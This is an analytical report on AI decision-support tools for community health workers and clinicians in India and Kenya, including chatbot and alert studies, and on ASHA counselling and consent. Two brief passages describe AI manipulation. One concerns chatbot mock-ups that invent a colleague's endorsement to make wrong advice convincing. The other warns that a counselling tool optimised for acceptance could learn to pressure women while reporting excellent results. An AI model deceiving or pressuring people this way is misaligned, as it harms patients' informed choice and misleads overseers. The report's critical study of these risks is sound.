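Questions about a particular patient are harder, partly because the ASHA may not know which facts matter. According to Microsoft, a woman told an ASHA that she had missed her period for two months but wasn't pregnant. Using ASHABot made the ASHA confident enough to tell the woman that she had nothing to worry about. Microsoft's article does not mention a pregnancy test. Even accurate general information about missed periods might not justify reassuring this woman.

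In another case, an ASHA mixed up the vaccines for two babies in a crowded session. ASHABot told her that she could give the missed vaccines the following month. She was relieved, and said that otherwise she would have gone back to the children's homes repeatedly to check on them. The answer may have been correct about the schedule, but those visits would have given her a chance to notice if either baby became ill. A supervisor who knew about the mix-up could also have changed how the sessions ran.

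Whether a chatbot can find an answer in its documents is a poor guide to whether one of these questions needs a person. ASHABot escalated a question when it found no answer, but documents about missed periods or vaccine schedules are easy to find, so questions on these topics may not be escalated even when they need a person. A safer system would also escalate questions that mention a danger sign or a mistake in treatment, or that leave out a fact that would change the answer.

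Tests on questions about individual patients are less encouraging than the Rwandan ratings. *IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 invented cases of fever, based on patterns from clinics in Oyo State, Nigeria. The models had to choose between emergency referral, same-day referral and treatment at the clinic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, choosing correctly in 67.5 per cent of cases, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 43 per cent. Half of the cases needed emergency referral, so a system that always chose it would have scored 50 per cent.

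All six models got a perfect safety score because none of them assigned an emergency case to treatment at the clinic. But two of them almost never gave an answer that the scoring software could read, and unreadable answers counted as safe. A model that sent every patient to hospital would also get a perfect score. One author alone decided which answers were correct, with no panel of doctors to check them, and the study's lead author founded a company whose product uses Claude Sonnet. The results are therefore weak evidence for choosing between the models, but a good reason not to let any of them decide alone where a patient should be treated.

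ASHAs also ask about conflicts in families. One asked ASHABot what a woman called Priyanka should do after a fight with her husband, and another asked whether there should be child marriage. A chatbot can immediately give the legal age of marriage or a helpline number. What Priyanka should do depends on whether she is in danger, what she wants and who else in the village would find out. The Rwandan ratings are little help here, since only 72 of the 5,609 questions were about gender-based violence, and a random sample of 506 would include about six.

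ASHAs need a trained person they can phone with these questions, preferably someone outside the village. These questions also need more privacy than ordinary clinical ones. One ASHA avoided asking ASHABot about domestic violence because she feared that someone could trace the question back to her and that a leak would harm the woman's family. Her fear was reasonable, since the researchers logged the conversations and one of them included Priyanka's name.

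## Alerts to the worker, and how well people catch AI errors

Unlike a chatbot, an alert can help a worker who doesn't know that she has a question. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* gives an example from Nairobi, where the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow box appeared on her screen with advice to check his heart, because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says that on any other day she would have sent him home.

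The alert came from AI Consult, a tool at Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Two large studies in 2025 tested it with real patients. They also show how trained clinicians respond when software flags a problem with their decisions, which matters for any plan that relies on a person to catch the software's mistakes.

### Red, yellow and green

Penda's clinicians type their notes into an electronic record. Each time a clinician finishes a field, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the medicines, the record system sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. Its instructions include Kenyan guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics and examples of each colour.

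A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell, which the clinician can open or ignore, marks a moderate concern. A red alert opens a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before she continues, but she can still leave her plan as it is, so the final decision is always hers. She also makes her own decision before she sees the software's feedback, so she is less likely to adopt its answer just because she doesn't have one.

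An earlier version gave feedback only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60 per cent of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change, so Penda moved the check to the end of each field.

### Fewer errors in the notes

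*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave the AI tool to about half the clinicians at each clinic. For the others, it ran in "shadow mode", which logged the alerts without showing them. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

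| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

From March, the tool prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one treatment error for about every 14. By these figures, the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from roughly 34 to 29 per cent, and the share with a treatment error from 57 to 49 per cent. This is a worthwhile improvement, but the doctors still found fault with the treatment in about half the visits where the clinician had AI help.

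The doctors often disagreed with each other. Their agreement on whether a treatment error had occurred was 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such disagreement makes the totals unreliable, but it would not normally create a difference between two groups when the raters don't know which group they are rating.

A bigger problem is that the doctors rated notes, and the tool's alerts prompt clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. A clinician who asked about a cough but didn't write it down would look careless to a reviewer, and an alert that made her write it down would count as a prevented error. That may be partly why errors in the history fell the most. OpenAI also funded the study, and several of its employees were authors.

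The alert colours tracked the doctors' judgements. When the last treatment alert was red, the doctors found a treatment error in 68 per cent of visits, compared with 54 per cent for yellow and 34 per cent for green. A clinician who treats green as approval will therefore stop checking in many visits where the doctors would find an error.

### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

For the first month, clinicians largely carried on as before. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last alert of at least one type was still red when the visit ended. This share started at 35 to 40 per cent, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Some clinicians didn't see the alerts in time because the system had slowed down as more people used it. Others wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicines.

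Penda made the software faster and coached clinicians to type during the visit. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and discussed cases where an alert had improved care. Managers also sent each clinician her own left-in-red rate and her ranking among colleagues. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among the rest. The effects on diagnosis and treatment grew over the same period. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching, but the software fixes came at about the same time, so the study can't separate their effects.

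Ranking clinicians by how often they clear red alerts is also risky, because they can clear one by examining the patient again, by changing a prescription they had good reason to give, or just by typing the missing words. By the end, the most compliant tenth of clinicians left almost no visits in red. Since some red alerts are wrong, a rate of zero may mean that a clinician has stopped questioning the alerts. The clinicians who ignored the most alerts got worse towards the end, so looking only at the average would miss two opposite problems.

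An alert can protect a patient only if someone sees it. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the tool had produced several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements and red alerts did not always appear. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the software, running hidden from the clinician, had also logged red alerts.

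### The randomised trial

A second study tested whether AI Consult improved patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The tool again used GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken.

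The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two doctors reviewed each reported event without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose clinicians had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, but this interval includes 1, so the result is also compatible with no effect. In absolute terms, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

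NPR reported this as a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but that figure refers to the adjusted odds of failure. The clinics counted eight more failures with the tool than without it.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

The trial randomised clinicians rather than patients. Because clinicians work at different clinics and see different numbers of people, the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics where most patients saw a clinician with the tool, perhaps because people there are sicker or poorer, the tool will look worse than it is.

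An invented example with two clinics shows how far this can go.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, yet the combined rate is higher with AI because most of its patients were at clinic A. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The remedy is to compare like with like, which the trial did with a model of this form:

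log odds of failure = baseline + β × AI + clinic effect + clinician effect

AI is 1 for patients whose clinician had the tool and 0 for the others, and the adjusted odds ratio is e^β. Without the clinician effect, one busy clinician with many failures can dominate the count for her group.

Agweyu and colleagues do not explain why their raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, but the uneven spread of patients is the most likely reason. The adjusted figure is the better estimate of the tool's effect, but it relies on only 196 failures and on the adjustment correctly accounting for differences between clinicians. Because the result changes direction with the adjustment, it is a poor basis for claiming that the tool either helped or hurt patients.

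### Better notes, similar outcomes

The trial did find that clinicians with the tool wrote better notes. Doctors who reviewed 2,000 visits rated these clinicians higher on diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the record, with adjusted odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. There are several reasons why this might not show up as fewer treatment failures.

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. Suppose the tool prevents 7 treatment errors per 100 visits, as the earlier study suggested, and that one error in 20, a figure invented for this example, would have led to a treatment failure. The tool would prevent 3.5 failures per 1,000 patients. The trial was designed to detect a fall from 20 to 10 per 1,000, so it would probably miss an effect this small. Bilal Mateen of PATH, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference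 would take about 139,000 people.

Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. Treating high blood pressure properly may prevent a stroke ten years later, but it won't relieve the cough a patient has this week. Patients also may not buy the medicine or get the test that a better plan recommends.

Good care can even look like treatment failure. In the 2025 study, 12.3 per cent of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9 per cent of those who received inappropriate ones. Patients seem to have been happier to leave with a drug, even one they didn't need. So if a clinician follows an alert and withholds an antibiotic, the patient may return with the same cold, which could count as a failure.

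Another explanation is that the notes improved more than the care did. The trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use, malaria prescribing, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or referrals of malnourished children. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed real differences. But if treatment had improved as much as the written plans, some sign of it might have appeared in what clinicians prescribed. Average spending on antibiotics did fall by 15 cents per patient, and running the model cost 4 cents. That comparison was not planned in advance and leaves out the cost of building the software and training people to use it.

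The trial was also a hard test of the tool. Penda already had regular audits and an older reminder system that had raised guideline adherence from 40 to over 90 per cent, so it had less room to improve than most clinics. The earlier rollout had ended only four days before the trial began, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably just spent weeks learning from the same alerts.

Future studies could avoid relying on health workers' notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, 2026) deployed AI support for health workers at two Nigerian clinics and evaluated it with on-site doctors and laboratory tests. A doctor who examines the same patient can tell whether a diagnosis is right, not only whether it fits the notes.

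### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They judged 918 safe and appropriate, or mostly so, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate (31 somewhat and 11 clearly). Clinicians fully followed 195 of the alerts, and the doctors judged 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions unjustified.

The paper's diagram of the decisions shows nearly the opposite of clinicians obeying bad advice, though that last number could easily be read as evidence that they do.

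| Clinician's response | All red alerts | Decisions judged unjustified | Unsafe alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 15 | 9 |
| Followed partly | 573 | 487 | 16 |
| Did not follow | 232 | 214 | 17 |
| Total | 1,000 | 716 | 42 |

In 701 of the 716 unjustified decisions, the clinician followed an alert only partly or not at all. The doctors mainly thought clinicians were turning down good advice. An earlier study of AI Consult, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), had similar findings. Clinicians fully removed the risks in their first notes in only 8.0 per cent of encounters, and in 12.1 per cent of those where they changed the notes.

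Some of the refusals may have been more reasonable than they looked. The doctors read the notes but didn't see the patient, and a clinician who knew that a drug was out of stock or that a family couldn't pay for a test may not have written it down. One Penda clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient vomited everything. Njeri finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and says the rest are seldom wrong. In the 2025 study, doctors found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits where the last alert on diagnosis was red.

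The last column of the table is the best available test of whether a trained person catches the AI's errors. Clinicians fully followed 9 of the 42 unsafe alerts (21 per cent), about the same as their rate for all alerts. They showed some discernment, refusing 40 per cent of unsafe alerts outright compared with 23 per cent of alerts in general. They partly followed the other 16, and whether those count as caught errors depends on whether the clinicians left out the dangerous part. The catch rate in this small sample was therefore somewhere between 40 and 79 per cent.

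In the expected-harm rule, d for trained clinicians may therefore be well below the 95 per cent that a planner might hope for. Clinicians also refused 215 alerts that the doctors did not consider unsafe, about 13 for each of the 17 unsafe alerts they refused. The review covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often the software displayed green when the clinician was making a dangerous mistake. In those cases she had no alert to accept or refuse.

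The trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths, and an independent review linked none of them to AI Consult. With so few events, the trial could easily have missed a rare harm. A human check clearly reduces the danger from bad advice, but these results don't support the claim that it makes the AI safe.

### A correct citation for a wrong dose

Showing people where AI advice comes from can help them check it. AIFYA, a tablet tool for newborn care in Bungoma County in western Kenya, uses a model based on GPT-4 and links each recommendation to the relevant page of the national protocols. Staff must acknowledge, change or reject each recommendation before they can continue. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) reports an evaluation of the tool that ran from September 2024 to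 June 2025.

Newborn specialists reviewed recommendations for 118 selected scenarios and rated 88 correct, 18 partly correct and 12 incorrect. The study defined incorrect as potentially unsafe or contrary to the guidelines. Only five citations were wrong, so at least seven of the incorrect recommendations came with a citation that the reviewers accepted. A nurse who followed one of those links would have found a page that seemed to support the advice.

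In a closer look at 40 difficult scenarios about doses and fluids, most of the problems involved adjusting for weight in extremely premature babies. A nurse can use a citation to confirm that a dose per kilogram is in the protocol, but still has to notice when the tool has applied it wrongly to a particular baby. Showing the weight, the dose per kilogram and the multiplication next to the citation link would make such errors easier to notice.

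Kuria and colleagues did not measure whether staff followed the recommendations or caught the wrong ones, so the forced choice between accepting and rejecting remains untested. The paper also gives inconsistent numbers of cases and hospitals. Of the 33 staff who answered a survey, 17 named over-dependence on technology as their main concern, ahead of the AI's accuracy.

### When ASHAs follow wrong advice

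Clinical officers have years more training than ASHAs, but they still followed about a fifth of the unsafe red alerts in full. Chinasa Okolo and colleagues found that many community health workers in rural India assumed an AI app must be accurate because it was a machine. The workers also valued its results as support for their own advice to families, even when they couldn't follow the explanation.

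*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how well health workers catch AI errors. In August 2024, 61 ASHAs in Rajasthan saw mock-ups of WhatsApp conversations and said whether they would follow the advice. Half of the answers were deliberately wrong. On questions with a clear official answer, such as when to give a vaccine, the ASHAs accepted 85 per cent of the correct answers and 59 per cent of the wrong ones. On harder questions, such as what to do when a family resists a hospital birth, they accepted 62 per cent of the wrong ones.

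How the chatbot presented information made a large difference. The mock-ups gave the same information in four ways: as plain facts, as what most local ASHAs do, as a story about a fellow ASHA, and as health department guidance.

| Voice of the chatbot | ASHAs who preferred it | Wrong advice followed, clear questions | Wrong advice followed, harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | 22 of 61 | 56% | 53% |
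| What most ASHAs do | 36 of 61 | 57% | 80% |
| A fellow ASHA's story | 53 of 61 | 90% | 100% |
| Health department | 11 of 61 | 9% | 7% |

The ASHAs' favourite voice also misled them most often. In one mock-up, the chatbot wrongly stated that a child who misses the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. One ASHA had never heard of this rule, but the message added that another ASHA at her health centre had given the same advice, so she accepted it and thought it might be a new update.

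ASHAs said the official voice made them slow down and compare the answer with their training. They still accepted about 90 per cent of its correct advice, so they weren't simply rejecting everything. Each percentage is based on only 11 to 21 answers, but a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

This doesn't mean that every chatbot should sound like a government circular. Most of the false claims the ASHAs judged were about rules they had studied, which made the errors easier to spot. If a chatbot wrongly described a new medicine in the same official voice, an ASHA would have nothing to compare it with. She might also get used to the tone after a few weeks. The ASHAs were also reading still images in a study, with no sick child in front of them. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest a friendly voice for general learning and an official one, with a citation, for doses and referrals. A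 simpler lesson is that a chatbot should never invent a colleague to make its advice more convincing.

Another possibility is to give workers explanations they can explore. In a 2024 study by Ian Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, community health workers in rural India tried a prototype that let them explore how an AI judged whether a child was malnourished. In interviews, they showed a better understanding of the AI and were more willing to dispute its decisions. That is promising, but workers who are more willing to dispute decisions may not dispute the right ones. A better test would be to plant known errors, as the chatbot study did, and count how many the workers catch.

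### Whether two judgements are better than one

Laboratory research gives a more general reason for doubt. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. Combinations also did better when the person alone was more accurate than the AI, probably because a more accurate person is better at judging when to overrule it.

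Much of the argument about human checks is about which comparison to use. A health department that has clinical officers and no AI wants to know whether adding the tool would improve on what it has, and the average result is encouraging. If a department is deciding whether a person should approve each output, it needs to know whether her approval makes the results more accurate than the AI's alone. The average result for that comparison is discouraging.

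Neither Penda study tested the AI alone, which would be hard to do in an ordinary clinic because GPT-4o relied on what the clinician had already asked, examined and typed. It could flag the baby's fast heart rate, but Njeri had to hear the murmur. Many of the laboratory experiments gave the person and the AI the same information, so they would miss the benefit of a person gathering information the AI lacks. That benefit is also a reason to use health workers for what they can see and hear, rather than mainly to check the software's output.

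### Alert fatigue and loss of skill

People who get too many alerts stop reading them. Early versions of AI Consult showed red whenever the patient's history was incomplete. The missing details were often reasonable to ask for, but getting all of them would have taken far more time than Penda's clinicians had, so Penda made the rule more lenient. In another early version, closing a red pop-up triggered a new check of the half-written note, which could produce another pop-up.

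Even after these fixes, the first round of checks produced at least one red alert in 35 to 45 per cent of visits. Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour, which would mean a red pop-up about every half hour. Dealing with them takes time. In the 2025 study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, though in the trial it took 11 minutes in both groups. An ASHA who is already expected to do hundreds of screenings a day has no time for the pop-ups and would probably learn to dismiss them.

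Over months or years, a worker might also lose or gain skills she needs to check the AI. At Penda, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians with the tool, and stayed at 45 to 50 per cent among those without it. This suggests that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the software flagged them. But they may also have learned what to type to avoid a pop-up.

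Evidence from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, is more worrying. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. The study was not randomised, and other changes could explain part of the drop. But the centres measured the doctors with the AI off, which Penda did not do for clinicians who had been using the tool.

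Penda could easily run the same test. Its shadow mode can hide the alerts on a few randomly chosen days and log how often each clinician would have received a red one. If a clinician's rate is lower than before she had the tool, she has learned something, and if it is higher, she has come to depend on the tool. Red alerts about immediate danger could stay visible on those days.

For a new ASHA, the greater risk is that she never develops the skill. If an app always reminds her to ask about feeding, she may not learn why feeding matters, and she will forget to ask when her phone is dead.

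### Designs that improved checking

The strongest evidence is for making alerts automatic, early and few, and for coaching people to use them. Together, these changes halved the share of Penda's visits that ended with a red alert. They made clinicians act on alerts more often, which helps only if the alerts are usually right. Only one design, an official voice with explicit guidance, clearly helped ASHAs reject wrong advice, and so far this has been shown only in mock-ups. Citations and compulsory approval are popular with developers, but the AIFYA study did not test whether they help people catch errors.

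A programme could measure the catch rate before launch by giving workers realistic cases with planted errors, including both wrong advice and omissions by the AI. It should repeat the test a few months later, when the novelty has worn off and workers have come to trust the tool. If ASHAs catch 40 per cent of the errors in training, without the distractions of a crying baby or a queue, the programme should not assume they will catch more in a village.

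Until there are such measurements for ASHAs, alerts to them should mostly prompt actions that do little harm if the AI is wrong. For the two-kilo baby, these include "weigh him again", "ask how often he has fed today" and "phone the ANM". An alert to cancel a visit or keep a sleepy baby at home could do more harm if it is wrong, because the ASHA may follow it even when she has doubts.

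## Counselling, consent and judgement in the home

An alert that reminds an ASHA to refer a sleepy baby can't get his grandmother to agree to the journey. To persuade her, the ASHA relies on what she has learned about the household over years. Registers and apps have no field for most of this knowledge.

### Work that no form records

Researchers call this invisible work, meaning labour that employers and the public don't notice, value or pay for. For *Invisible Work in Two Frontline Health Contexts* (2022), Ming, Kamath and colleagues interviewed 15 ASHAs in Uttar Pradesh in late 2021. Caste could affect whether families let them in. One said that people would not have let her onto their premises if she had been from a lower caste. Another asks for a glass of water and takes a few sips to show that she does not consider herself superior. A third goes home to purify herself after working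 with someone from a lower caste, so some families may have good reason to be wary of her.

One ASHA can advise women on menstruation and intimacy because they treat her as a friend. When another stands in for an absent colleague, she enters the colleague's name in the records because the colleague did the hard work of building the relationship. Anyone analysing those records would not know the substitute had been there. Some ASHAs also pay patients' expenses, or bribe officials to get patients to hospital.

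Part of this work keeps the health system running. *The invisible work of maintenance in community health* (Verdezoto Dias, Bagalkot and colleagues, 2021) describes frontline workers in Karnataka as "system-builders" who anticipate problems and deal with gaps in pregnancy care. According to Bot Populi's *when care work becomes data work*, ASHAs know which pregnant women need repeated visits because transport to the health centre is uncertain.

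*Counseling Is a Relationship Not Just a Skill* (Ved and Scott, 2020) argues that an ASHA's influence depends on trust that she builds over time, partly by getting families services that work. When the programme began, an ASHA had to attend a birth to receive her incentive for it. That rule changed some years later, but ASHAs still commonly accompany women in labour. A large survey that Ved and Scott discuss linked this practice to better care.

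Recording more of this work could win ASHAs recognition, but it could also expose them. One ASHA told Ming and colleagues that her husband and children help with half of her work because there is too much information to keep track of. A supervisor could read that as evidence of overwork or as a breach of the rules. Families have even more to lose, because a database of households that conceal illness or quarrel over contraception could seriously harm them if a relative or a local official got hold of it.

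### Twenty unannounced phone calls

Knowing a family well doesn't guarantee good counselling. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) studied how 20 ASHAs in southern Rajasthan respond when a woman raises an objection. The ASHAs had an average of 13 years' experience. In each session, someone from a partner non-profit handed the ASHA a phone and told her a woman wanted advice. The caller was an actor with a script, and the researchers waited until after the call to ask for consent to use the recording.

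In ten calls, the woman had a nine-month-old daughter and wanted to delay another pregnancy, but her family objected and she had heard worrying things about the Antara injection. In the other ten, she had four daughters, and her husband and mother-in-law wanted her to keep trying for a son. The ASHAs often avoided the woman's concern in one of four ways.

| What the caller raised | How one ASHA responded | What remained unanswered |
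|---|---|---|
| Without a son, who will support us in old age? | Another pregnancy would be risky | How the couple would manage in old age |
| Women say that Antara upsets their periods | There is no problem | The side effect, which is real and common |
| How do I convince my husband and mother-in-law? | "We will explain" | What anyone would say to them |
| What about the contraceptive pill? | She did not know much about it and recommended condoms | How the pill works and whether it would suit her |

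Sehgal and colleagues compare these replies with Motivational Interviewing, a counselling method in which the counsellor asks open questions, listens and seeks permission before advising. Its founders use the term "righting reflex" for the urge to correct people or solve their problems for them. One caller asked who would look after her children while she recovered from a sterilisation. The ASHA said the caller's eldest daughter and in-laws would help, without asking whether they were able or willing to.

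Some of the failures came from gaps in medical knowledge. The ASHAs' estimates of recovery time after sterilisation ranged from eight days to two months, and none of them said she was unsure. But ASHAs who knew the right advice did not always give it. One twice told the caller that getting pregnant again with a nine-month-old at home would do no harm, then correctly explained the risks in her interview.

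A few ASHAs did much better. One offered to speak to the caller's mother-in-law if the caller wanted her to, and invited the caller to ring again at any time. Another said in her interview that she brings the woman, her husband and her mother-in-law together, but also talks to the woman privately by phone in case she can't speak freely in front of them. More experienced ASHAs did not seem more likely to respond in these ways.

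A short call from a stranger is a poor substitute for a home visit, and some of the ASHAs seemed to think the government was assessing them. ASHAs can normally visit several times and talk to relatives separately, so the calls probably understate what they achieve over months. The calls are better evidence of what an ASHA says first when someone surprises her with an objection. In most of the calls, the ASHA never asked what the caller herself wanted.

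### More information as the answer

A larger study found a similar pattern in Bihar. Goldwater, Hashmi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 146 ASHAs and 291 young mothers in 2019 for *Community health workers’ counseling is based on a deficit model*. They told the interviewees about women who had rejected an ASHA's advice, then asked why each woman had refused and what the ASHA should have said to convince her. The "deficit model" is the assumption that people refuse advice because they lack information.

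The table gives the share of ASHAs who mentioned social pressures and priorities, such as a family's wishes, and the share who mentioned health.

| Advice the woman rejected | Social reason for refusing | Social argument to convince her | Health reason for refusing | Health argument to convince her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraception before a first child | 64% | 0% | 52% | 98% |
| Contraception after a second child | 71% | 19% | 25% | 33% |
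| Birth in a clinic | 42% | 0% | 46% | 88% |
| Vaccinating a baby | 15% | 20% | 85% | 96% |

Each row is based on only about 36 ASHAs, but the gap for a first child is far too large to be chance. The ASHAs knew that families put pressure on women, and the question had reminded them that someone in the household disagreed with the advice, yet none suggested addressing that pressure.

Part of the gap may come from the wording of the question, which asked what an ASHA should have *said*. A respondent might not mention waiting until the mother-in-law was out, or bringing along a neighbour who had used the method. Training can't fully explain the gap either, because the mothers answered in much the same way. On contraception before a first child, 63 per cent of them gave a social reason for refusing, but 2 per cent suggested a social argument.

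The national training manual covers listening, drawing out concerns and avoiding arguments, according to Sehgal and colleagues, but several of the Rajasthan ASHAs remembered being told to go back and explain again. Repeating the facts makes sense if a mother has heard a false rumour about a vaccine. It is unlikely to help a woman who already accepts that a fifth pregnancy is risky but whose husband wants a son.

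### When a refusal is a good result

Goldwater and colleagues want ASHAs to get better at persuading people. That is a reasonable aim when a newborn needs hospital care, but a poor one for family planning. The woman in their first contraception story has no children yet and may have refused because she wants a baby, in which case there is no barrier for the ASHA to overcome.

India has particular reason to be careful. During the Emergency of 1975–77, when the central government suspended civil liberties, officials with quotas pressed or forced large numbers of people into sterilisation. Female sterilisation is still the country's most common contraceptive method. When a woman has the operation, the ASHA who counselled, motivated and followed up with her is paid, so an ASHA can miss out on this payment if a woman declines.

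Pressure short of force can still take away a woman's choice. Sehgal and colleagues cite research that counts scare tactics, one-sided advice and a narrow choice of methods as forms of coercion. One ASHA they interviewed described returning to the same household four or five times. She told families that contraceptive pills could damage the uterus and that they should choose the operation. The warning is false, and a tool that helped her make it more convincingly would do harm.

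Sehgal and colleagues instead judge counselling by *contraceptive autonomy*, a woman's ability to make and act on an informed, voluntary decision, including a decision to wait or use nothing. To see how much the choice of measure matters, suppose two ASHAs each counsel 100 women and, in each group, 40 would want sterilisation if they understood the options and felt free to choose.

| | First ASHA | Second ASHA |
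|---|---|---|
| Operations | 55 | 35 |
| Women who wanted the operation and had it | 37 | 34 |
| Women who wanted it and did not have it | 3 | 6 |
| Women who had it without wanting it | 18 | 1 |
| Women with the wrong outcome for them | 21 | 7 |

The first ASHA does better if judged by the number of operations, and she earns 20 more payments, but she does three times as badly if judged by what the women wanted. Her mistakes are also harder to undo, because a woman who missed the operation can usually have it later, while reversing one is difficult and often fails.

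Developers of any AI counselling tool face the same choice. If they train it to increase the number of women who accept a method, it may learn to use whatever pressure works, and its reported results will look excellent. To protect women's choices, a programme has to ask them, privately and after the conversation, whether they understood their options and felt free to refuse. That costs more than counting operations, and a woman may not answer honestly if the interviewer knows her ASHA.

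### Whether the work has to stay human

Alhumaidi and Alharbi (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Community Health Nursing Education and Practice*, argue that AI can't replace a community nurse because it can't simulate empathy and presence, exercise moral judgement about matters such as domestic violence, or stand beside a vulnerable family at home. They add that an identifiable person must be accountable for care.

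Much of this is an argument that AI does the work badly. A chatbot may miss the wife who falls silent when her husband walks in, but better software or a camera could reduce that weakness. Human performance needs testing too, since neither Ming and colleagues nor Sehgal and colleagues measured how often ASHAs notice violence or fear. Alhumaidi and Alharbi's own evidence is thin. They describe their conclusions as a vision, and only about a quarter of the sources in their review had data from community settings.

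The case for a human worker is stronger when a task requires more than explaining things well. Software can explain an operation and record a woman's agreement, but her consent means little unless she could also have refused. If she refuses and her family insists, she may need someone to face them with her or tell the clinic to stop. A hospital could let an app cancel the operation, so the need for a person depends partly on how institutions choose to work, but an app can't go home with her afterwards.

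Keeping someone company may require a person for a more basic reason. Shweta Raj, the ASHA in Delhi, told Millennium Post that a chatbot "cannot sit with someone until the fear passes". A woman in labour may value an ASHA's company partly because the ASHA gave up a night's sleep to be there, a sacrifice software doesn't make. Some women may still find a voice on the phone comforting enough, and they should decide that for themselves.

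These arguments support having a person available when a woman agrees to an operation, may be in danger or needs someone to go with her. They don't show that the person has to be an ASHA, and they give little reason why a person must do all the explaining.

### The counselling women actually get

Many women get little human counselling. In the survey that Ved and Scott discuss, only 31 per cent of mothers received adequate home visits in the first week after birth, and ASHAs spent 8.8 per cent of their time visiting women who had recently given birth. The health ministry's much higher figure covers a later year and presumably comes from the programme's own records, which affect ASHAs' pay. Ved and Scott suggest that some ASHAs may skip visits because they have no scale or thermometer and feel they have little to offer.

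Some women and girls also prefer not to ask a person. Disha Didi, a WhatsApp chatbot from the Ipas Development Foundation, covers periods, contraception, abortion and infections in Hindi and Bengali. Girls can use its menus without typing a question. Volunteers told IDR, an Indian media platform on social issues, that many girls were uncomfortable raising these subjects at home or school and found the chatbot more private and less judgemental.

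This is second-hand evidence about girls who already use the chatbot, but their preference is easy to understand. An ASHA lives in the village and probably knows the girl's mother. That closeness helps her get into the house, but it can also give the girl a reason to hide things from her.

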